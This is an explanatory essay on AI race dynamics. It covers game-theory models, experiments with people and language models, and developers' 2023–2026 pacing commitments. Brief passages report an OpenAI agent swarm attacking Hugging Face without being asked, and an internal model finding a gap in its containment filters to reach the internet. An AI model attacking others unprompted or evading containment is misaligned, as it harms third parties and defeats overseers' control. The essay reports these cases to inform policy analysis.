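In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paused firm is still in danger as long as its capability exceeds the safety level, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh consider how the second model would change if existing technology remained dangerous forever.

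A firm would then face the present risk whether or not it stopped, so it would consider only how much risk further progress would add. A severe but constant hazard therefore could not end the race. A higher level of risk throughout would even prolong it, because firms that expect a disaster soon have little future profit to protect. Similarly, two firms too far above the safety level in the first model prefer to race.

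If firms could resume development after stopping, the upper limit would no longer hold. The threat to resume could support an earlier stop, as it supports pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but it could also sustain a longer race.

### What the models leave out

Both models have only two firms, with the same profit function and discount rate. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more firms if each firm sees immediately when another stops. But Fudenberg and Koh analyse pacing only for two firms. With more firms, there would be more rivals to watch and more that might be unwilling to slow down.

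The firms also know the hazard and the safety level, and they agree about both. Real AI developers disagree widely about the danger. Suppose one firm in the first example believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The second firm expects 0.435 from joint racing and 0.40 from joint pacing, so it would race even if it were certain its rival would pace forever. More transparency about capabilities would not change its mind, though evidence about the risk might.

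The version with a deployment lag assumes that internal models pose no danger. If they could cause a disaster before release, a firm racing in secret would face the risk sooner, which would make cheating less attractive. The firm would also expose its rival to a danger the rival could not see.

Finally, no firm can win the race outright. If a firm cheats, its rival can respond by racing for as long as the industry survives. If the first firm to reach some level of capability took the whole market, or could stop its rival from developing further, the threat of future racing would do little to deter it, just as the threat of retaliation does little to deter an arms rival whose first strike would disarm the victim.

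Other models do include a prize for finishing first. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a working paper described by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Each firm decides only once how much safety to give up for speed, so nobody can punish it later. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms in this model may keep racing even after the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. But if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors slow down too. This requires a promise that the firm cannot easily break, but not a threat of future racing.

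## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and how people play it

A prize for finishing first is also the main reason why people describe the AI race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. They expect the first state to build superintelligence, or AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field, to gain a lasting advantage over the others. Critics reply that a state that loses control of its own AI wins nothing. On their view the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. (The name comes from a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone.)

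### A prize that does not shrink

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma by contrasting AGI with overfishing. Countries that overfish earn less and less as the fish run out. They can see the damage and punish each other next season, so sustainable fishing may eventually become the best choice for all. A lead in AI, however, uses nothing up and may even help the leader advance faster, and rivals cannot easily see it. The race may also have only one round, after which the loser may be unable to retaliate, like the victim of a disarming first strike.

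*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues against this view but quotes two people who hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break away and race for a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it may be the same act. A state that refrains from building one therefore has nothing to retaliate with.

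The table ranks the outcomes for one side from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first column is the ranking that *Why AGI is not like climate change* gives for AGI, and the second is its ranking for a fishery in the long run:

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

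The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in how each side ranks its top two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers racing while the other holds back to joint restraint, and does best to race whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, that preference is reversed and each side does best to match the other, so joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria.

### Which beliefs turn one game into the other

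*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* treats racing as a gamble. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, it gains W and the other loses W. With probability p the winner loses control, and both sides suffer a loss of D. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing alone is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is better than joint restraint only if

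p < W/(W + D)

Suppose that W is 10 and D is 90, so that the limit is 10%. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one side at a lower and a higher risk:

| Outcome for one side | 5% risk of losing control | 20% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| It holds back alone | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk of losing control, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is a stag hunt. If losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk would be enough to make it a stag hunt. If losing control were only as bad as winning is good, the risk would have to exceed 50%, which is close to what Ash claimed. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, according to the essay.

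In the stag hunt, the temptation to cheat is negative, so the incentive condition holds even if the parties place no value on the future. They can cooperate without threatening each other with punishment, even in a single round or a known last round. This removes the main arguments for pessimism about a race that is decided only once.

The parties still have to trust each other. At a 20% risk, each side should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the other will too. At 11%, just above the limit, it has to be 90% sure. Fear of losing the race doesn't change which game the parties are in, because nobody loses to a rival that holds back, but it does raise the trust they need. If a rival's victory meant a loss of 30 instead of 10, the required chance at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 62%.

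Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will race regardless. The second will then race too, because it expects −18 from a joint race and −26 from holding back alone. *Why AGI is not like climate change* accepts that the game would move towards a stag hunt if racers were likely to lose control, but only once both sides know this and know that the other knows it. It suggests that public demonstrations of AI systems doing things their operators did not intend could help, as could monitoring the computing power each side uses.

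Rising capabilities could make the race more or less like a prisoner's dilemma. If they make AI harder to control, p rises and restraint becomes more attractive. But the prize may also grow, while a loss that is already total cannot get much worse. In the example with a 20% risk, the prisoner's dilemma returns once the prize exceeds 22.5. The prize may be larger for the people who decide than for their country. One commenter on the essay points out that a leader may see superintelligence as a way to avoid ageing and death.

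Better safety research can leave both sides worse off. If it reduces the risk from 20% to 5%, two sides that had been holding back will both race, and each side's expected payoff will fall from 0 to −4.5. They would still be better off than in a race at the higher risk.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the belief in a decisive military advantage, which makes states want to race, also makes the race dangerous. They expect the race to increase the risks of great-power war and loss of control. A state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack first, as in the theory of declining powers. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

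*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, allows for both games despite its title. In its model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived costs of acceleration, the countries are likely to accelerate. If the costs are higher, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still race. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that accumulating risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

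### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control has to be before two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either races or pauses to make its AI safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all). A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, which would do harm C to each state.

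Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. How much it helps depends on technological uncertainty, σ. Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2. Call this chance q. A state whose rival is pausing prefers to pause too if

0.15(1 + C) ≥ W(1 − 0.5/q)

The left side is what a winner can expect to lose because it raced. The right side is the winner's advantage multiplied by the share of its wins that it owes to racing. A similar condition shows when a state would pause even if its rival raced. For equally capable states, the formulas give these limits on C:

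| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

In the middle column the game is a stag hunt. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when uncertainty is greater, because uncertainty reduces the advantage of racing. As in the repeated dilemma, scaling up all the payoffs together changes nothing, because C is measured in units of a safe win.

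Unequal states behave differently. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard pauses only if C exceeds about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

If both states pause in this model, one of them still wins later, but safely. The model therefore supports a temporary halt for safety work more than a permanent ban. The 15% risk is also an assumption, based on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5% and racing gave a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the first limit in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The states choose only once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

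They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite warnings by scientists, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is evidence of growing concern, but it does not show whether any government's C has passed the limits in the table. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

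When either outcome is possible, much depends on whether a state believes its rival is racing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only the US government seems so far to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. But in 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to develop superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that an American think tank cited this as a reason not to stop. A company's plan can influence what a rival government expects, even though it doesn't establish what the company's own government intends.

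### A simulated race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of players took the roles of two technology companies. In each round, both chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them by 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them by 1.5. Each also received a small payment:

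| Player's move | Rival moves safely | Rival moves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who were level shared them. The winner then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser faced no such risk and kept their small payments.

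The table shows what players could expect if each made the same move throughout the race:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both always unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

With these fixed strategies, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three treatments falls in that range. At 10%, two players earn more if both race than if both play safe. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt.

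If players can change their moves during a nine-round race, one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. That move carries a risk of only 10% even in the 90% treatment, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium when players can respond to each other.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment, and analysed the decisions of 338. From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' scores on a separate test of willingness to gamble didn't predict their moves.

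The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that players' behaviour did not match their original model. In a simple comparison, players made unsafe moves significantly more often in this treatment than in the other two, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the state of the race and the players' backgrounds. About 69% of the players in this treatment were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others.

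The rival's last move had the clearest influence. If the rival had just moved unsafely, a player's odds of moving unsafely were about 2.3 times as high. A player who would otherwise move unsafely half the time would then do so about 70% of the time.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had moved safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to 57%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reversed. On average over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to move unsafely, perhaps because unsafe moves had put them ahead.

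Fernández Domingos and Han describe the findings about the rival's moves and falling behind as exploratory, because they looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without one. It also leaves out the shared danger that could make the AI race a stag hunt. A winner's setback did not harm the loser, so players had no reason to hold back to protect themselves from a rival's mistakes.

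### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The first column below shows how often they moved unsafely in the first five rounds. The other columns cover whole races, but the figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | First five rounds | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
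|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Nearly always | Not reported | Almost never |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 56% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

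The three Gemini models played more safely as the risk increased, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 followed the incentives in the table of fixed strategies most closely, racing when a joint race yielded more and holding back when the risk was greatest.

GPT-5.4-nano moved unsafely about as often as people did, but the rival's last move predicted little about the model's next one. For people and for Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move was the best predictor. People also varied much more. Pham and colleagues identified eleven typical patterns of play, which covered 87% of the players' sequences of moves. Human players showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's sequences all fell into two.

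In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect on how often models moved unsafely. GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the leaders moved unsafely more often. Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano moved unsafely about 85% of the time in any position.

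Describing the executive as the most risk-seeking type instead of the most cautious raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models on which Pham and colleagues tested this. A model's choices in this game therefore reveal little about any stable attitude to risk.

The models may not have understood the game well either. Pham and colleagues tested this on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. The seven models in the table may have done better, but without the same test, we can't tell whether their safe moves reflect caution or mistakes.

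### What a fixed prize leaves out

In both experiments the prize was 100 units however long the race lasted, and the payments for each round also stayed the same. The experiments therefore test how players respond to a rival and to falling behind, but not to growing stakes. A step in the first round counted as much towards winning as a step in the last. A player who meant to race had no larger prize to wait for, unlike the untrustworthy partners who behave well until the stakes are high. An experiment could test whether players wait like this only if the prize grew each round and players knew it was growing.

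## AI developers' promises to slow down, 2023 to 2026

The prize in these experiments never grew, but the stakes of AI development have risen quickly since 2023. Over the same period, leading developers have gone from ignoring calls for a pause to announcing their own limits. Some of these limits depend on what rivals do, so they test whether competitors will reciprocate. A company that unilaterally stops training because one of its models has broken out of its test environment may only be protecting itself.

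### How fast the stakes have grown

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimate that task length doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year.

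The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Its top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the recent trend is about 14 points a year. The index has no natural zero, so these gains cannot be expressed as percentages.

Progress may also be accelerating. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the difference.

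OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and *The Business Times* reported more than $40 billion in August 2026. Investment has grown more slowly from a much larger base. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial share sale on record.

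Revenue is the closest of these figures to temptation, because a developer that races while its rivals hold back can win customers as soon as it has a better model. But temptation includes only the extra revenue from cheating, and a company would earn most of its revenue anyway. Investment is closest to the value of future cooperation, because investors pay today for profits they expect over many years. But they may also expect large profits from a race, and only what a developer would gain by pacing rather than racing would deter it from cheating. Capability affects both temptation and the value of future cooperation, and also the risk of disaster. Nobody has measured either of the first two in AI development, so we cannot tell which is growing faster.

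### Early promises and their conditions

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No leading developer paused. The letter asked for a large concession from every developer at once, and none of them had a way to check whether the others were complying.

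Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. On this view, a pause has become more useful as AI has become more dangerous.

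In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

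The clause resembles tit-for-tat, but it is a weak deterrent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, it saves time and money while exposing everyone to more danger, so little of the harm falls specifically on the rival that moved first. The clause also applies only when a rival releases a system, so a company that raced in secret would not trigger it.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses the critic Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which includes the loss of this unilateral commitment.

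A company with a long lead can wait without falling behind, so the new condition makes commercial sense. But if several developers adopt it while only a few months apart, each can say its lead is too small, and nobody has to stop. A similar weakness affects promises that take effect only if every rival makes them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a pledge of this kind that Anthropic made earlier in 2026 and argues that Anthropic would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse.

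In July, employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The employees could not commit their companies to one, but Amodei adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" two months later.

### OpenAI's pauses after incidents

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked, without being asked to, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI began a two-week pause in training models for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources to safety.

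The second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. In its November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI acknowledges that this pause was costly. It had decided to pause without knowing what standards its competitors were applying.

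These pauses were larger sacrifices than most of the formal promises required, but they are poor evidence of reciprocity. OpenAI did not make them conditional on anyone else's restraint, and an incident gives a company its own strong reasons to stop, such as the risk of a worse escape or action by regulators. The pauses suggest that a visible failure can temporarily put a company in the high-risk case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it slows down whatever its rival does. They do not show what a company would do if the danger were equally great but nothing had gone wrong yet.

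### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei proposed pacing AI development. He defined this as taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm that they are, without stopping training altogether. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure.

He proposed that frontier companies first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, whether or not other companies did the same.

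That was a small concession, since evaluators do not slow development. But they could make it easier for rivals to trust later promises to slow down. On the same day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the concession.

Anthropic began to act within a week by announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. By mid-October, a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR was to publish the results of its risk assessments.

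On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements give less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under a later White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz hopes that this first phase will lead to fuller access.

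Mowshowitz is not satisfied with Anthropic either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that neither company has fully delivered on the promise of employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

Information that would reassure rival developers can also help them go faster. METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's progress under an earlier arrangement, not as an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic removed a great deal from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained that the exact causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing conclusions without the underlying details, but then rivals have to trust the evaluators.

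### The White House accord and the channel with China

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The accord involved more companies than the exchange between Amodei and Altman, but its measures do not limit how fast a company develops AI.

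It also did not remove the desire to lead. One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic said after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place". If every developer believes this, each will see its own lead as a safety measure, and none can safely let another go ahead.

A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a dialogue between the two governments, with another exchange due by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the channel. It could help prevent a misunderstanding in an emergency, but it does not require either country to give up any capability. In Kydd's terms, a government that intended to race would be just as willing to agree to it as one that did not.

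People disagree about how much the rest of the plan depends on China. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He thinks the American lead is far too short for that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause its research as soon as possible, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

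Unlike the existing channel, Lifland's plan makes restraint conditional. Its weakness is that an opening pause long enough to persuade China would use up part of the lead the United States would need if the negotiations failed.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On 22 November, OpenAI took a step that its rivals could see and measure by publishing its models' perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word or symbol, so lower scores are better. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If this is the natural logarithm, a model with a score of 0.99 is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.7 equally likely continuations, compared with 2.1 for a score of 0.76.

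That small difference came with large changes in ability. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics. OpenAI expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

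In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why the company disclosed this information. He accepts that it helps competitors judge the company's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would pass until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit. This would be close to what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

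The proposal still lacks the terms that would make it a commitment. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. Comparable figures from other developers were still unavailable the day after publication, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

Companies would also be difficult to compare because they divide text into different units and train on different data. Microsoft's head of AI has objected that their scores are not directly comparable. A common limit would at least need test data that every company could use.

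A limit on perplexity could also miss most of the progress, because perplexity measures only pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the company's gains in that time came from later stages of training, especially teaching models to reason. A company could therefore have obeyed a strict limit on perplexity and still raced. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so such a limit would restrict companies more today than in 2024.

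### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced the pacing campaign's first actual delay on 30 November. Pretraining of its next model had been due to begin in November, but the company put it off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wanted to use the time to make the model better aligned and harder to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January. The company also moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others.

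A second measure limits the use of AI to build better AI. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency lengthen the period. Anthropic's own measures are experiments rather than permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

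Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial in a race". He estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. A company gives up more progress in a delay of the same length when AI is improving faster.

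But Anthropic did not stop all progress during the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, which makes up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of each measure:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
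|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as a legal requirement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland reports that the postponed pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The figures in the table are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the legal requirement assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. They still suggest that the waiting period, though less conspicuous, matters more than the postponement, because it applies again with each new model and the postponement happens only once.

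Outsiders cannot check the postponement directly because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. That gives the claim some credibility, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days.

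The cost of the delay is also unclear. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, although it later put some further releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but part of that increase may have come from funds that had to buy the shares because the company was joining a stock index.

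### Have rivals matched these steps?

Osgood's strategy depends on concessions that a rival can see and match. By early December 2026, the record was as follows:

| Step | Could rivals verify it? | Did a rival match it? | Did a larger step follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Partly, through published assessments | OpenAI did so in part | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait |
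| White House accord | Partly, through outside auditors | Six companies signed together | Not yet |
| OpenAI's perplexity figures | The figures are public, but OpenAI measured them | Not by 23 November | A proposal without a limit or date |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Not directly | No comparable delay | A proposed law |

The companies have begun to match each other's transparency but not their delays. A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but did not respond with a delay of their own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

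It is too early to call this a refusal. OpenAI took two months to sign its first agreements with evaluators, and a company might slow its training without announcing it. Both companies have also contributed to the exchange, with OpenAI revealing more about its pretraining than Anthropic had.

Anthropic says rivals copy it because of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", which does not involve punishment. He asks new employees who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. This may work well for evaluators, which attract safety-minded staff at a modest cost, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress. Mowshowitz adds that a leader who pulls others towards better practices also gets them to race faster.

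Anthropic will decide when to end its delay based on its own progress on safety, not on what others have done, so a rival loses nothing by ignoring the delay. The rival would therefore have no reason to follow in a prisoner's dilemma, but it might follow in a stag hunt, since a rival that fears losing control of its own AI could be waiting for a sign that it would not be slowing down alone.

Amodei doubts that voluntary steps will be enough. He wants the rules to be law, as they are in aviation and medicine, because one careless developer could endanger everyone.

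### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

The demand for legislation has revived the suspicion that the leading developers want to keep out competition. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that these developers would help write rules that only companies with large legal departments could follow, making it hard for newcomers to challenge them. He also objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could shut it down.

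The history of cartels partly supports the objection. A new developer that refused to slow down could end an agreement on pacing, just as new firms ended many cartels. A law that kept newcomers out would therefore make pacing easier to sustain, but it would also protect the profits of the companies already at the frontier. We can infer little from their support for such a law about whether they care more about pacing or profits.

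The reply is that Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies. A waiting period hurts the companies with the best models most, because they lose the most valuable help with their research and their competitors can use the time to catch up. Pacing also slows the growth of both firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

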